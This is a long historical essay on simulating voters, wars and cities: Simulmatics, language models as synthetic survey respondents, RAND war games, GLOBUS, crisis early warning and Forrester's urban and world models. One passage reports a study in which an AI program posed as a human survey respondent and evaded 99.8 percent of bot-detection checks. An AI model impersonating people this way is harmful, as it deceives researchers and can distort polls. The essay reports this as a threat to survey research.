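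Kennedy's campaign received its own reports in late August 1960, about ten weeks before the vote. Chicago Boyz's *Summer Rerun* (2018) quotes the report on religion, which concluded that Kennedy had already lost "the bulk of the votes" that an openly anti-Catholic campaign would cost him. He therefore had little more to lose by confronting the issue, and could gain among Catholics and people who disliked prejudice. This useful reasoning depended on the model, because the campaign could not have learned from an ordinary poll how many more voters would defect.

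In September Kennedy did address his religion directly, in a speech to Protestant ministers in Houston, but the firm was not his only source of advice. His pollster, Louis Harris, supplied figures down to the county level and tracked them over time, according to the JFK Library's *A Tale of Two Campaigns*. Lepore thinks the firm may only have confirmed what was already "fairly commonplace political wisdom" among Kennedy's advisers. One Democratic adviser, Newton Minow, had written that such a simulation could not work, was immoral and should be illegal.

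The larger claims came from Harper's magazine, which after the election described a "People Machine" that had helped to elect Kennedy. Newspapers across the country took up the story. Thomas Morgan, who wrote the article, worked for Simulmatics as a publicist, which Harper's did not mention. Business Standard's *Before Google and Facebook* adds that he had edited the reports he was describing. People who feared the machine and people who wanted to buy its services were therefore both relying on an account by the company's own publicist.

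### From Goldwater to Saigon

Pool, Abelson and Popkin tried the method again on the 1964 election, using opinions on civil rights, nuclear weapons and social welfare in place of religion, and again reported a close fit. This was in some ways a harder test, because Barry Goldwater lost almost everywhere but carried five states of the Deep South, so the map of 1960 was a poor guide. However, they published the results in 1965, when everyone knew which issues had mattered. Choosing the right issues in advance is a large part of forecasting an election, and the table of old polls could not show which ones to choose.

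The company did badly outside the academic journals. The New York Times hired it to analyse the 1962 midterm elections, but the partnership ended in acrimony. By 1964 the writer Irving Kristol was calling it "a struggling little company", in a passage quoted on (Roughly) Daily. Lepore blames computers that were too slow and expensive, and a shortage of data. An advertiser who wanted to predict reactions to a new dog food had no data comparable to thirty years of polls.

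In 1965 the firm opened an office in Saigon and began studying Vietnamese villagers' opinions for the Defense Department. One analyst called the models of the war "precise but not necessarily accurate", since they gave results to the second decimal place and nobody knew whether they were true. At home, the firm tried to predict riots. It named a date and time for one in Rochester, New York, and afterwards said the riot had happened on schedule but police had kept it small. The firm could have used that explanation to defend its forecast after almost any outcome. Most of the firm's founding scientists refused to go to Vietnam, students protested against the work, and by August 1970 the company was bankrupt.

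### Ancestor or footnote?

Lepore (2020) argues in *IF THEN* that Simulmatics anticipated the modern data industry by collecting personal data, sorting people into types, and selling predictions of their behaviour. She calls the firm "the missing link in the history of technology". She told boyd that everything it had done badly "has since been done well".

Lepore's evidence is the company's own papers, which she found in the library of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They are strong evidence of the founders' aims, which do resemble those of later firms, but weaker evidence of influence, since a company that almost everyone forgot could hardly have served as a model. Kramer, in *History Does Not Compute*, describes one link through Stewart Brand, an early promoter of computer culture who admired Pool's later books, but those books were about communications technology and freedom,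 not the simulation of voters. Lepore also dismisses the boasts of Cambridge Analytica, the firm that claimed to have swayed the 2016 election, as the "same flimflam", which is hard to reconcile with her remark that others now do the job well.

McKelvey gives more weight to databases and direct mail. He began his research after finding a 1972 book, *Computers and Political Campaigning*, which mentions Simulmatics in a footnote and then covers mailing lists and voter files. One handbook is a small sample, but its author wrote for people who ran campaigns, two years after the company collapsed, and had no reason to hide a useful method.

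*Operations Research in Planning Political Campaign Strategies* reports on John Tunney's 1970 campaign for the Senate in California, where an analyst ranked precincts for registration drives and for getting supporters to the polls. The campaign needed to know where an hour of a volunteer's time would produce the most votes, but it did not need a theory of why people voted as they did. In the late 1970s the conservative fundraiser Richard Viguerie took in more than $15 million a year through computerised letters. His computers recorded who had given money, and he wrote to those people again.

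Direct mail gave campaigns faster feedback than the simulation did. A fundraiser who tests two letters knows within weeks which one raised more money, while Simulmatics could check its model only once every four years. This makes McKelvey's account of how campaigns came to work the more convincing one, though neither technology has a good record of persuading voters. Mail has been much less successful at changing minds than at raising money. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact, including mail, had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate.

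Part of the Simulmatics method survived among academics and pollsters. *Computer Simulation of State Electorates*, a 1972 article, used national surveys to estimate opinion in each of the fifty states. Statisticians later replaced the raw average for each voter type with a regression, which uses data from similar types to improve the estimates for types with few respondents. They then weighted the estimates by the number of people of each type in each place, as Pool's team had. Pollsters call this method multilevel regression and poststratification. In 2017 the British firm YouGov used it to correctly forecast a hung parliament when most polls pointed to a Conservative majority.

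Lepore also revives a moral objection from Eugene Burdick, a political theorist who turned down work at Simulmatics and attacked it in a novel, *The 480* (1964). Burdick thought that candidates who sent each type of voter a different message would divide citizens, who ought to hear one case for the common good and judge it together. The objection holds whether or not the predictions are accurate. It applies to Viguerie's letters as much as to the People Machine, and less strongly to any politician who gives one speech to farmers and another to bankers.

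### Language models as respondents

Researchers have since tried to replace the table of types with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. Lisa Argyle, Ethan Busby and colleagues published the best-known early test, *Out of One, Many*, in 2023. They wrote short first-person descriptions of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, using each person's race, age, sex, party, ideology and similar details. They gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, each description followed by an unfinished sentence about whom the person had voted for, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the candidates' names.

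GPT-3's choice matched the person's actual vote in 85 percent of cases for 2012, 87 percent for 2016 and 89 percent for 2020. The 2020 result is the most impressive, because GPT-3's training text predated that election. But a strong Republican's vote is easy to guess without a computer. Among people who leaned towards neither party, GPT-3 matched only 53 percent of votes in 2020, little better than chance.

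Matching averages is also easier than matching the relations between opinions. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT rate political and social groups in place of survey participants. The average ratings were close to the human ones but varied too little. When the team used the data to estimate how traits such as age or party related to the ratings, 48 percent of the estimates differed significantly from those based on people, and about a third of these had the wrong sign. The same prompt also gave different results a few months later.

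The most thorough test of 2025 was *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*, by Tianyi Peng, George Gui and colleagues. They built a "twin" of each member of an American panel from that person's answers to more than 500 questions. They ran 19 preregistered studies in which the people and their twins answered new questions, some about material that had never appeared before. The twins' answers were 75 percent accurate, but their correlation with the people's answers was only about 0.2.

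Both figures can be true. Suppose half of a group answers 40 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the other half answers 80. A twin that always answers 60 misses everyone by 20 points, so it is 80 percent accurate on this scale, yet its answers do not distinguish one person from another. In the study, simple demographic personas were as accurate as the detailed twins. The personal details did raise the correlation, which is the measure that matters to a researcher interested in individuals.

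Twins were less accurate on political questions than on social or personality questions, and more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views. *Large Language Models That Replace Human Participants Can Harmfully Misportray and Flatten Identity Groups* (2025), by Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson, compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. The models often answered as outsiders imagine a group would, and made its members too similar. Simulmatics had treated everyone in a type as interchangeable because its table could not record differences between them. A language model can give a nearly stereotypical answer even when it has a page of detail about a person.

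New issues remain difficult too. For *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023), Junsol Kim and Byungkyu Lee trained a model on almost fifty years of answers to the General Social Survey. Its estimates of public opinion had a correlation of 0.98 with the real figures for years when the survey had skipped a familiar question, but 0.67 for questions that were not in its training data. Predictions were also less accurate for racial minorities, poorer people and those without a party.

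Training language models on more surveys brings their answers closer to people's. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions* (2025), Joseph Suh and colleagues used 3,362 questions and reduced the gap between simulated and human answers by up to 46 percent, and the model also improved on surveys outside the training data. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Akaash Kolluri and colleagues report that training a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments brought its answers on studies it had not seen 26 percent closer to people's. Most of these tests used models that their makers have since replaced, so the exact error rates will soon be out of date.

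A simulation used to forecast an election must also predict votes that have not yet been cast. Leah von der Heyde and colleagues, in *United in Diversity?* (2024), gave GPT-4 Turbo descriptions of about 26,000 people in the European Union's 27 member states and asked how each would vote in that year's European Parliament election. The forecasts largely failed, and their accuracy varied by country. Adding people's political attitudes to the descriptions improved the forecasts, but those attitudes had to come from a survey of real people.

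Researchers today are as free to choose their rules as Pool's team was in 1960, when it decided to double non-voting among cross-pressured voters. They decide which language model to use, how to word the description and how much randomness to allow. Jamie Cummins tried 252 combinations of such choices in *The Threat of Analytic Flexibility in Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Data* (2025) and found that the quality of the results varied widely, and that a combination that did well on one measure could do badly on another. Critics could at least read the 1960 rule and object to the doubling, but nobody can check the billions of numerical weights inside a language model in the same way.

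Jessica Hullman and colleagues, in *This Human Study Did Not Involve Human Subjects* (2026), recommend that researchers who want to confirm a finding also survey some real people and use their answers to correct the simulated ones statistically. The correction depends on knowing that these respondents are people. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood tested a program that took online surveys while posing as a human. It passed 99.8 percent of the checks meant to catch inattentive or automated respondents. He calculated that 10 to 52 such fake responses would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election.

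## Could relations between states be simulated and forecast?

Pool's team had more than 100,000 old poll interviews, but there were no records of a war between two nuclear powers. In the 1950s two groups at RAND tried to make up for this lack of data by playing games about the Cold War. The groups disagreed about how much the players should be allowed to decide.

### Two Cold War games

The mathematicians Alexander Mood and Olaf Helmer wanted a game that analysts could repeat to test strategies. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes the version they played in 1954. Over two weeks, the players jointly managed nineteen countries, each with a five-commodity economy. They traded, made alliances, sponsored sabotage and fought, all under fixed rules. Helmer wanted political experts to help set up the model but not to exercise judgement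 while it ran. The player would act as "something like an analogue computer", producing decisions in response to stimuli.

RAND's social scientists thought this left out politics, culture and psychology. They also argued that the mathematicians still relied on judgement, which was hidden in the numbers they chose. In the rival game that Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer and others designed, specialists played governments and could try any move that the referees found plausible. Players sent their moves secretly to the referees, who could leak them or pass on false versions. A team called "Nature" added events that no government controls, such as famines and the deaths of leaders. *Organizing Complexity* points out that the social scientists were still influenced by their colleagues, since people played games all over RAND.

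The mathematicians reasonably objected that if a second round of free play ends differently, nobody can tell whether the new strategy or the new players caused the change.

In one round of the mathematicians' game, the United States and the Soviet Union began by using hydrogen bombs, and a third player, who ran a fictional Middle East, occupied both countries. The social scientists played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956 and never used a nuclear weapon. Players who had called for bold policies in print became cautious. *Moral Choices* attributes this to realism, which made players feel responsible for the consequences.

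A simpler explanation is that the rules rewarded whoever struck first. In attacks below the highest level, a country that had not yet been hit that year could destroy half of its target's capital, but one that had been hit could destroy only 30 percent. In the social scientists' game, the referees could reject moves that seemed out of character, so their own expectations may have helped to keep the peace. Too few rounds were played to separate these effects from the effect of realism.

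The role-played game spread to the State Department and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Reid Pauly later counted two uses of nuclear weapons in 26 games played there from 1958 to 1972. After one game at MIT, a committed Democrat among the students announced a new sympathy for John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State. Players can learn this kind of lesson from a game even if it does not forecast events.

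### People and equations together

Harold Guetzkow of Northwestern University combined the two approaches in the Inter-Nation Simulation. *Endogenizing Politics* (2024), a history of the GLOBUS model, describes five imaginary nations, each with two players, one for domestic and one for foreign policy. The players exchanged written messages and read a shared newspaper. They divided their nation's resources among consumption, investment and armed force, and decided on trade, alliances and war.

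Equations then calculated the results, which Bremer (1970), in *National and International Systems*, sets out in detail. A nation that could produce at most 38,000 units of consumption had to produce at least 90 percent of that amount to survive. One that could produce 190,000 needed only half. Players in poor nations therefore had little left for arms or investment. Consumption and military security each produced a satisfaction score, and the average of the two, S, affected the leaders' chance of staying in office:

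chance = 0.01 × (11 − L) × S + 0.1 × (L − 1)

L is the leaders' freedom to ignore the public, from 1 to 10. If satisfaction, S, falls from 8 to 4, the chance of staying in office falls from 80 to 40 percent for leaders with an L of 1, but only from 98 to 94 percent for leaders with an L of 10. When satisfaction was low enough, a revolution could also break out and destroy a fifth of the nation's resources. The direction of these effects is plausible, but the numbers were conventions that nobody had measured in real governments.

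In the summer of 1961, Charles and Margaret Hermann tested the simulation by replaying the crisis of 1914. *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I* (Hermann and Hermann, 1967) reports two runs with students as decision-makers. The Hermanns set the equations to resemble Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia, and gave the students disguised versions of the history and the diplomatic messages. They also wrote personality sketches of the original leaders, such as Conrad, the Austrian chief of staff.

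Whether the simulation ended in war was a poor test by itself, because the real crisis happened only once and might have ended differently. So the Hermanns also compared perceptions of hostility and military capability in the students' messages with those in the documents of 1914. Earlier research on those documents had suggested that leaders who feel threatened enough may go to war even if they think they are weaker than their enemies. But results from so few countries are fragile, and one pattern in the historical data was statistically significant for the five powers but not when Serbia was added.

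The simulation also had no geography, a serious omission because generals in the 1914 crisis worried about how fast trains could carry troops to a border. The disguise was imperfect too, since a messenger apparently suggested the parallel with 1914 to several players near the end of one run. The Hermanns called the work a pilot project to try out a way of evaluating simulations, and warned against treating it as a direct validation of this simulation.

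Stuart Bremer later replaced the players with rules in a program called SIPER. His simulated governments had several ways to forecast what a rival would do next. Suppose a rival's forces have grown from 100 to 110 to 130. A government that expects no change predicts 130. One that expects the last increase to repeat predicts 150, one that fits a straight line predicts about 143, and one that takes the average predicts about 113. Another rule let a government use whichever method would have worked best last time.

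Bremer compared relationships between national characteristics and behaviour in his program SIPER, in the Inter-Nation Simulation (which had human players) and in the real world. SIPER matched the real world in about two-thirds of cases and the Inter-Nation Simulation in just under half, which counts against the view that human players make a simulation realistic. However, SIPER's nations changed far too fast if each period stood for a year. The fit was better if a period stood for a decade, but a good fit is easier to get when the analyst can choose the length of a period after seeing the results.

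### The whole Cold War in one program

In 1959, at the University of Oklahoma, Oliver Benson wrote a diplomatic simulation with no human players, which Krend (1970) calls a pioneering attempt to turn loose assumptions about international behaviour into computer instructions. The defence company Raytheon attempted a much larger simulation for the Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency. Raytheon's *TEMPER* (1965) describes a model of the global Cold War that combined 117 countries into as many as 39 groups, with up to one Eastern, one Western and one neutral group in each of thirteen regions.

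TEMPER worked by feedback, with each group comparing the world it perceived with the world it wanted and acting to reduce the difference. The program updated the groups' forces, trade and alliances in weekly steps, usually over ten years, and stopped short of general nuclear war. Users could change a value, such as a group's readiness to use force, and see what followed.

Raytheon assumed that each group had a united population. Users could represent dissent and subversion only indirectly, through the way they defined the groups. This made the model poorly suited to Vietnam, where the United States was fighting in a civil war.

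The agency asked Ithiel de Sola Pool, who had helped to design the Simulmatics model of voters, to evaluate the political equations. Pool, White and colleagues (1966), in *TEMPER as a Model of International Relations*, recommended correcting errors and ambiguities, and removing or merging some routines. They thought the model potentially powerful, but their most radical proposal was to break it up into smaller models that analysts could use interactively during a crisis. Smaller models would have made errors easier to find, because in a program where threats affect budgets, budgets affect forces and forces affect threats, one wrong equation can distort results in distant parts of the program.

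John Raser, whom Bremer quotes, argued that TEMPER's weaknesses were likely to become permanent because the people who owned it had to justify it by using it at once. Guetzkow's simulation stayed with researchers who could keep changing it.

### Project Camelot

The US Army wanted to understand the causes of revolution and insurgency in developing countries, which TEMPER left out. In 1964 its Special Operations Research Office, at American University in Washington, began planning Project Camelot to study them. A planning document from that December proposed a general model of social systems that would make it possible to "predict and influence politically significant aspects of social change". The Army also wanted to know what a government could do to prevent an internal war. The planned budget was up to $6 million over several years.

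The project collapsed before anyone built the model. In 1965 Hugo Nutini, an anthropologist connected to Camelot, approached scholars in Chile without telling them that the Army was paying. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, who was teaching in Santiago and had turned down an invitation to take part, showed colleagues a letter that revealed the sponsor. Chilean newspapers and politicians were outraged, especially since American troops had landed in the Dominican Republic that April. No one had told the American ambassador about the project either. The Pentagon cancelled Camelot in July, and President Johnson ordered the State Department to review government-funded research abroad.

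The cancellation illustrates Wiener's warning that social scientists disturb what they study, since the Army's preparations alone for a study of political crises caused a political crisis in Chile. It doesn't show whether the model would have worked. Chileans also had good reason to doubt that the project was only research, because its plan included the word "influence".

### Counting events

From the 1960s, researchers studied foreign politics by turning newspaper reports into event data, which record who did what to whom and when. Charles McClelland's World Event Interaction Survey sorted threats, visits, agreements and attacks into categories. The Conflict and Peace Data Bank drew on about 70 sources and held some 500,000 events by 1980. Its coders placed each event on a scale from 1, for two nations voluntarily uniting, to 15, for war.

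With these counts, researchers could make forecasts without first agreeing on a theory of why states fight. But the counts depended on journalists, so if a newspaper opened a bureau in a country, the number of reported events there could rise even though nothing else had changed.

The most ambitious attempt to use such data was the Crisis Early Warning and Monitoring System, which political scientists and computer specialists developed from the late 1960s to the early 1980s. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded it for intelligence analysts through an office of "cybernetics technology". *Users Guide to the Early Warning and Monitoring System* (Davies and Bell, 1978) describes how an analyst at a terminal could look up events since 1966, follow relations between any two countries day by day, and get a monthly estimate of the probability of a crisis.

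In a related project, Gerald Hopple used z-scores to find unusual peaks of activity. A z-score measures how far a figure is from its average, in standard deviations. Suppose one country directs an average of 20 hostile acts a month at another, with a standard deviation of 5. A month with 35 has a z-score of 3, which is high enough to deserve attention, but either preparations for an invasion or a noisy negotiation could produce that score.

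The bigger difficulty is that crises are rare. Suppose analysts watch 1,000 pairs of countries, five of which will have a crisis next month. A system that catches 80 percent of crises and gives a false alarm for only 5 percent of the other pairs would produce four correct warnings and about fifty false ones, so more than nine in ten warnings would be false.

Hopple's project studied four historical cases in detail: Pearl Harbor, the German invasion of the Soviet Union, the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis. These cases can show what the months before a crisis looked like, but not how often similar months passed without one, so they cannot establish a false-alarm rate. In the *Final Report of the Cross-National Crisis Indicators Project*, Hopple (1978) praised much of the work on crises but called the field "theoretically primitive".

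### Deutsch's model in Berlin

Karl Deutsch also wanted an early warning system, but one based on equations for how governments behave. Earlier world models covered population, resources and pollution but largely left out politics. From 1979 to 1988, about forty people worked on GLOBUS under Bremer at the Science Center in Berlin. The model covered 25 countries and a "rest of the world", used about 8,000 equations and simulated the years 1970 to 2010. It calculated each country's economy, budget, trade, population and protests, along with its hostility and cooperation towards every other country.

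*Endogenizing Politics* gives the equation for American hostility towards the Soviet Union:

change in US hostility = 4.2 × (187.6 + 0.21 × Soviet hostility − US hostility)

The team estimated such figures from event data that weighted each act by its intensity. If Soviet hostility stays at 400, American hostility moves towards 271.6. If Soviet hostility rises to 500, American hostility moves towards 292.6, so each extra 100 points of Soviet hostility adds only 21 to the American figure. With no Soviet hostility at all, American hostility would still settle at 187.6. Most of the American hostility in this example therefore comes from a constant, which represents everything about the Cold War that the equation does not explain.

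A constant like that is useful only while the conditions behind it last. Wiener had objected for the same reason to combining figures from before and after the Bessemer process. In 1984 someone suggested that the team simulate German reunification, but the team declined because the subject was politically explosive and the model could not represent structural change. The two Germanies united in 1990 and the Soviet Union broke up the next year, with almost half of the simulated period still to come.

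GLOBUS had few users outside universities. A Social Democrat cited it in the West German parliament in 1985 to argue against protectionism, and staff presented it at the Pentagon. By August 1992 the personal computer version had about 100 registered users, mostly students and lecturers. In internal papers, the team expressed doubts about the model's validity that were largely absent from its publicity.

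### Ivan, Sam and the expert systems

In the 1980s researchers turned to artificial intelligence, which at the time usually meant programs that applied if-then rules taken from experts. RAND built a war game for the Pentagon in which such programs could replace the Soviet and American players. Analysts wrote several versions of each side's program, nicknamed Ivans and Sams. One Ivan might accept more risk than another, so analysts could see whether an American plan worked only against a cautious opponent. They could inspect every rule, but they could not ask Soviet leaders which Ivan they most resembled, and there was never a real war to compare with the game.

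Mallery (1994) reviewed such programs from the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, a paper first presented in 1988. He thought them promising for research but not ready for practical decisions, and he advised against applying the technology to critical areas of defence. For immediate use, he rightly recommended electronic mail and better ways to index and search documents, which would leave officials more time to think.

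### Did correlation replace understanding?

In *People of the Machine*, the historian Joy Rohde argues that the builders of these projects wanted to support human judgement with tools that would sift information or let analysts explore a model. As the projects struggled and the Defense Department became more involved after Vietnam, these tools gave way to systems "in which correlation replaces causality and prediction replaces understanding". She regards the result as a threat to democracy. In her 2017 article on the early warning system, summarised by the Ford School (2018), she argues that enthusiasm for computing overshadowed the social scientists' commitment to human agency.

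The early warning system fits this account best. Its designers went from trying to explain crises to looking for patterns that came before them. But analysts did not have to rely on the probability alone, because they could retrieve descriptions of the events behind a warning and decide what those events meant.

The other cases fit less well. Military funding alone does not explain a move away from causes, because the Navy paid for the 1914 replay and the Pentagon paid for TEMPER and the Ivans, all of which represented reasons for action. Causal equations also do not guarantee understanding, particularly in large numbers. GLOBUS, a civilian project, had 8,000 of them, and its users could learn little from a constant of 187.6 about why Washington distrusted Moscow.

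Testing a model's predictions can also show that its explanation is weaker than it looks. In 2010 Michael Ward, Brian Greenhill and Kristin Bakke re-examined a leading statistical model of why civil wars begin. Several of its causes were statistically significant, but the model did not give a probability above 50 percent to any of the 107 outbreaks in its own data. That threshold is severe for such rare events, but scholars had treated the model as an explanation for years without checking how well it could distinguish years when wars began from years when they did not.

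### Forecasts that can be scored

DARPA returned to the problem in the 2000s with the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System. Ward (2012), who worked on it, attributed the rapid growth of conflict forecasting to more detailed data on where and when violence happens, new statistical methods and faster computers. Researchers could now forecast conflict in a single district for a single month, and then check the forecast against what happened.

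Researchers have found that recent violence is the best guide to future violence. A forecaster who predicts more fighting wherever there was fighting last month will usually be right, but will miss every war that starts in a peaceful country. High overall accuracy can therefore come almost entirely from the easy cases. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call predicting new wars the hard problem of conflict prediction, because these are also the wars for which a warning would be most useful.

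VIEWS, a forecasting project based in Uppsala and Oslo, used its latest prediction challenge, which covered July 2024 to June 2025, to address another weakness. Teams had to forecast deaths in armed conflict for each country and month as a range of possible numbers with their probabilities. The main score, where lower is better, is the average distance between the forecast numbers and the real one, minus half the average distance between two numbers drawn at random from the forecast.

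Suppose a country is equally likely to have no deaths or 100 deaths next month. A team that predicts exactly 50 scores 50 whichever happens, while a team that gives each outcome a 50 percent chance gets the better score of 25. The second forecast is also more useful to an aid agency, which needs to prepare for the possibility of 100 deaths and would learn little from an average that cannot occur. The challenge also compared each team with simple benchmarks, which nobody could have done with TEMPER's ten-year runs.

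The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy institute, judged in *AI For Strategic Warning* (April 2025) that no AI system could yet reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. It added that the technology was changing rapidly, and the systems it assessed are older than the models of 2026. It expected the most from using AI to track indicators of conflict with more kinds of data and to work out possible outcomes and scenarios. DARPA's analysts had tried to track such indicators with newspaper reports in the 1970s, and RAND's social scientists had tried to work out scenarios with referees and a team called Nature.

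## What did feedback models of cities and the world contribute to policy?

Jay Forrester, the engineer who founded system dynamics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1956, thought that people usually knew how the parts of a company or a city affected one another but could not work out what all the parts would do together. He therefore thought that data were rarely the problem, although researchers who forecast conflict have improved their results by collecting more detailed data. Around 1970 he told American politicians that their programs for poor cities were making those cities poorer. His former students used the same method to argue that the world economy could not keep growing.

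### Stocks, flows and delays

A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, such as the number of homes in a city. Flows are the rates at which it changes, such as construction and demolition. The computer moves a system dynamics model forward in small steps:

new stock = old stock + (inflow − outflow) × length of step

Suppose a city has 100,000 low-cost homes, 90,000 low-income households and 80,000 jobs for them, one per household. Each year it builds 5,000 homes and demolishes 2 percent of the existing ones, and enough households arrive to fill half of the homes that were empty. The numbers are invented, except the demolition rate. *Diagrammatic Abstractions* (Ulak, 2023) derives that rate from the fifty-year life Forrester gave such housing.

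| Thousands | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 100 | 103 | 105.9 | 108.8 |
| Households | 90 | 95 | 99 | 102.5 |
| Empty homes | 10 | 8 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| Households without a job | 10 | 15 | 19 | 22.5 |

In the first year the city gains 5,000 homes and loses 2,000, while 5,000 households move in. This creates a feedback loop in which empty homes attract newcomers, who fill them and so reduce the attraction. After three years the city has about 9 percent more homes and more than twice as many households without a job. Delays can make matters worse, because people elsewhere who hear about the empty homes a few years late will keep coming after the homes have filled up.

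### Forrester's city

Forrester had no background in urban research. In 1968 John Collins, a former mayor of Boston, moved into the office next to his, and their conversations led to Forrester's book *Urban Dynamics* (1969). The Harvard Crimson's *An Answer from the Computer* (1971) describes the book's model, which has nine stocks. Three are types of business. New enterprises mature after about 12 years and start to decline about 20 years later. Three are types of housing. Premium homes become workers' homes after about 30 years, and homes for the "underemployed" 50 years after that. Forrester used "underemployed" to mean people who are out of work or have only unskilled or part-time jobs. The last three stocks are the underemployed, skilled workers, and managers.

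Forrester ran the model for 250 simulated years. During the first hundred, the city fills its land, and businesses, homes and jobs multiply. After that, nobody can build without demolishing something. Few new firms open, but the housing keeps ageing and getting cheaper, so underemployed people move in until crowding and unemployment make the city no more attractive than anywhere else. The city goes through several cycles of renewal and decay, each smaller than the last, and then stagnates permanently.

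He then tested four programs on the stagnant city, each for fifty years. One created jobs, and another trained 5 percent of the underemployed each year, at no cost and with complete success. Newcomers used up nearly all of the benefit of both. A third, federal aid, raised the number of underemployed people per available job by 9 percent. Low-cost housing did the most harm. It was meant to house 5 percent of the underemployed each year but housed only 2.5 percent, because the city ran short of land and workers. According to The Harvard Crimson, even this drew in many more poor people, raised taxes and took land that new firms needed.

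Forrester's remedy was to clear some of the old housing and give the land to employers. The resulting housing shortage would keep newcomers away while the economy recovered. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (Forrester, 1971), he argued that a city could do this without driving out its current low-income residents.

### Where the result came from

The harm from housing depends heavily on migration. William Patterson, an engineer who reviewed the book for Reason in *The Limits of "Urban Dynamics"*, pointed out that the model surrounds the city with a limitless environment, so the city can always attract more people. If nobody moves into the small city in the table above, it has 18,800 empty homes after three years but still only 10,000 households without a job. The program then wastes money but does not increase unemployment, unless the homes also take land from employers. Researchers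 can measure how strongly poor families respond to cheap housing, but Forrester did not base his figure on any data.

He also tested the housing program in a city that already had too much cheap housing and too few jobs. The program might have different effects in a city with a shortage of homes.

The model also simulates one city, while Congress was making policy for the whole country. If every city built the same homes, none would become more attractive than the others. Forrester accepted that urban programs could succeed if they raised the quality of life nationally, which makes his model weak evidence against a national program. Averch and Levine summarised his advice differently in an *Erratum* to their 1971 article on his work. They took it to mean that national programs would be reduced to education and better public understanding, while each city followed a laissez-faire policy that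 favoured productive business.

A city's averages can also hide what happens to its people. If a program trains 5,000 residents who then find skilled work, and 5,000 untrained people move in, the city has as many underemployed people as before. But the trained residents are better off, and the newcomers probably moved because they expected to be better off too.

Forrester's model also leaves out the suburbs. Ulak records that officials at the federal housing department, HUD, objected because employers and richer families had been moving there and taking their taxes with them. She also argues that the neat grid of identical boxes in Forrester's diagrams hid his political assumptions. It is hard to test how the diagrams affected readers, but anyone can check her complaint that he cited no research to support his assumptions.

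### Intuition and elected politicians

Forrester presented his conclusions to a House subcommittee in October 1970. He argued that people learn about cause and effect from simple situations, such as touching a hot stove, where the cause is close to the pain in time and place. In a city, the cause may lie decades back and in a different part of the system. People therefore treat symptoms, and when they find a policy with a large effect, they tend to push it in the wrong direction. Policies that help at first often do harm later, but voters notice the early benefits.

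If Forrester was right, a well-informed and honest legislator can still vote for the wrong program, and the public will then demand more of it. Lindblom had advised governments to take small steps and correct their mistakes, but that works badly if a mistake looks like a success for the first ten years. Forrester wanted governments to test laws on a model first, as engineers test an aircraft. He thought that legislators already used models in their heads, and that the assumptions in a computer model were at least explicit.

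Later experiments support part of Forrester's theory that intuition fails. In *Bathtub Dynamics* (2000), Linda Booth Sweeney and John Sterman gave graduate students at MIT's business school graphs of the water flowing into and out of a bathtub. Many could not sketch how the water level would change. But a model that calculates accurately from a false assumption still gives a false answer. Forrester's theory also made it easy to dismiss critics, because he could treat their objections as more evidence of failed intuition.

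His theory also left little room for voters to decide what a city was for. In private notes that Ulak found in his papers, Forrester complained that social experiment was "handicapped by a tradition requiring equality to all persons". He suggested exempting some cities from certain laws until someone had evaluated the experiment.

### What cities did with the model

Moynihan circulated *Urban Dynamics* in the Nixon White House. According to a history quoted in Legally Sociable's *The urban theory behind SimCity* (2019), the book's message was popular with conservative and libertarian writers and with Nixon officials. They had other reasons to oppose the programs of the 1960s, so the book probably did more to support their views than to change them.

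In 1972 HUD paid about $210,000 to test the model. Louis Alfeld, who directed the work, recounts in *Urban dynamics* (Alfeld, 1995) that the advisory committee refused to accept any relationship in the model without published research or data behind it, and so rejected almost everything. Alfeld's team asked the committee for alternative hypotheses to test, but HUD replied that its failure to supply any did not make the model's hypotheses correct. HUD was right, though Alfeld may also be right that the committee never took the time to learn the method.

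Meanwhile the team was advising Lowell, Massachusetts, an old mill town with 12 percent unemployment. The school board turned down a chance to buy an empty factory cheaply for a high school, arguing that the town needed the site for jobs. Six months later the computer company Wang bought the building, bringing 1,000 jobs. Alfeld is sure that the model helped, but admits that nobody could separate its influence from everything else going on. Residents were less enthusiastic about demolition, and their protests had already stopped a plan to clear slum housing for a highway.

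The clearest success was in Concord, the wealthy suburb where Forrester lived. Residents wanted to stop the town from growing. With Alfeld's help, they concluded that it would have to become less attractive in some way, and that limiting housing would be most effective. The town bought up building land along scenic roads and held back its utility lines. Between 1970 and 1990 the population rose only from 15,000 to 16,500, while the price of a typical three-bedroom house rose from $42,500 to over $300,000. Alfeld notes that only newcomers paid the higher price.

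Concord also shows why leaving the suburbs out of the model mattered. Forrester attributed the concentration of poor people in old cities to the cheap housing there, but poor people also had few other places to go if suburbs kept them out. Differences in attractiveness between places even out only if people are free to move between them.

### A model of the world

In July 1970 Forrester presented a world model at a conference for the Club of Rome, a private group of about a hundred people worried about population, resources and pollution. The model has five stocks: population, capital, natural resources, pollution and the share of capital used in farming. In the basic run, dwindling resources slow industry and then reduce the population. When Forrester cut the use of resources in the model by 75 percent, industry kept growing until pollution caused a collapse, in which the population fell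 to a sixth of its peak within twenty years.

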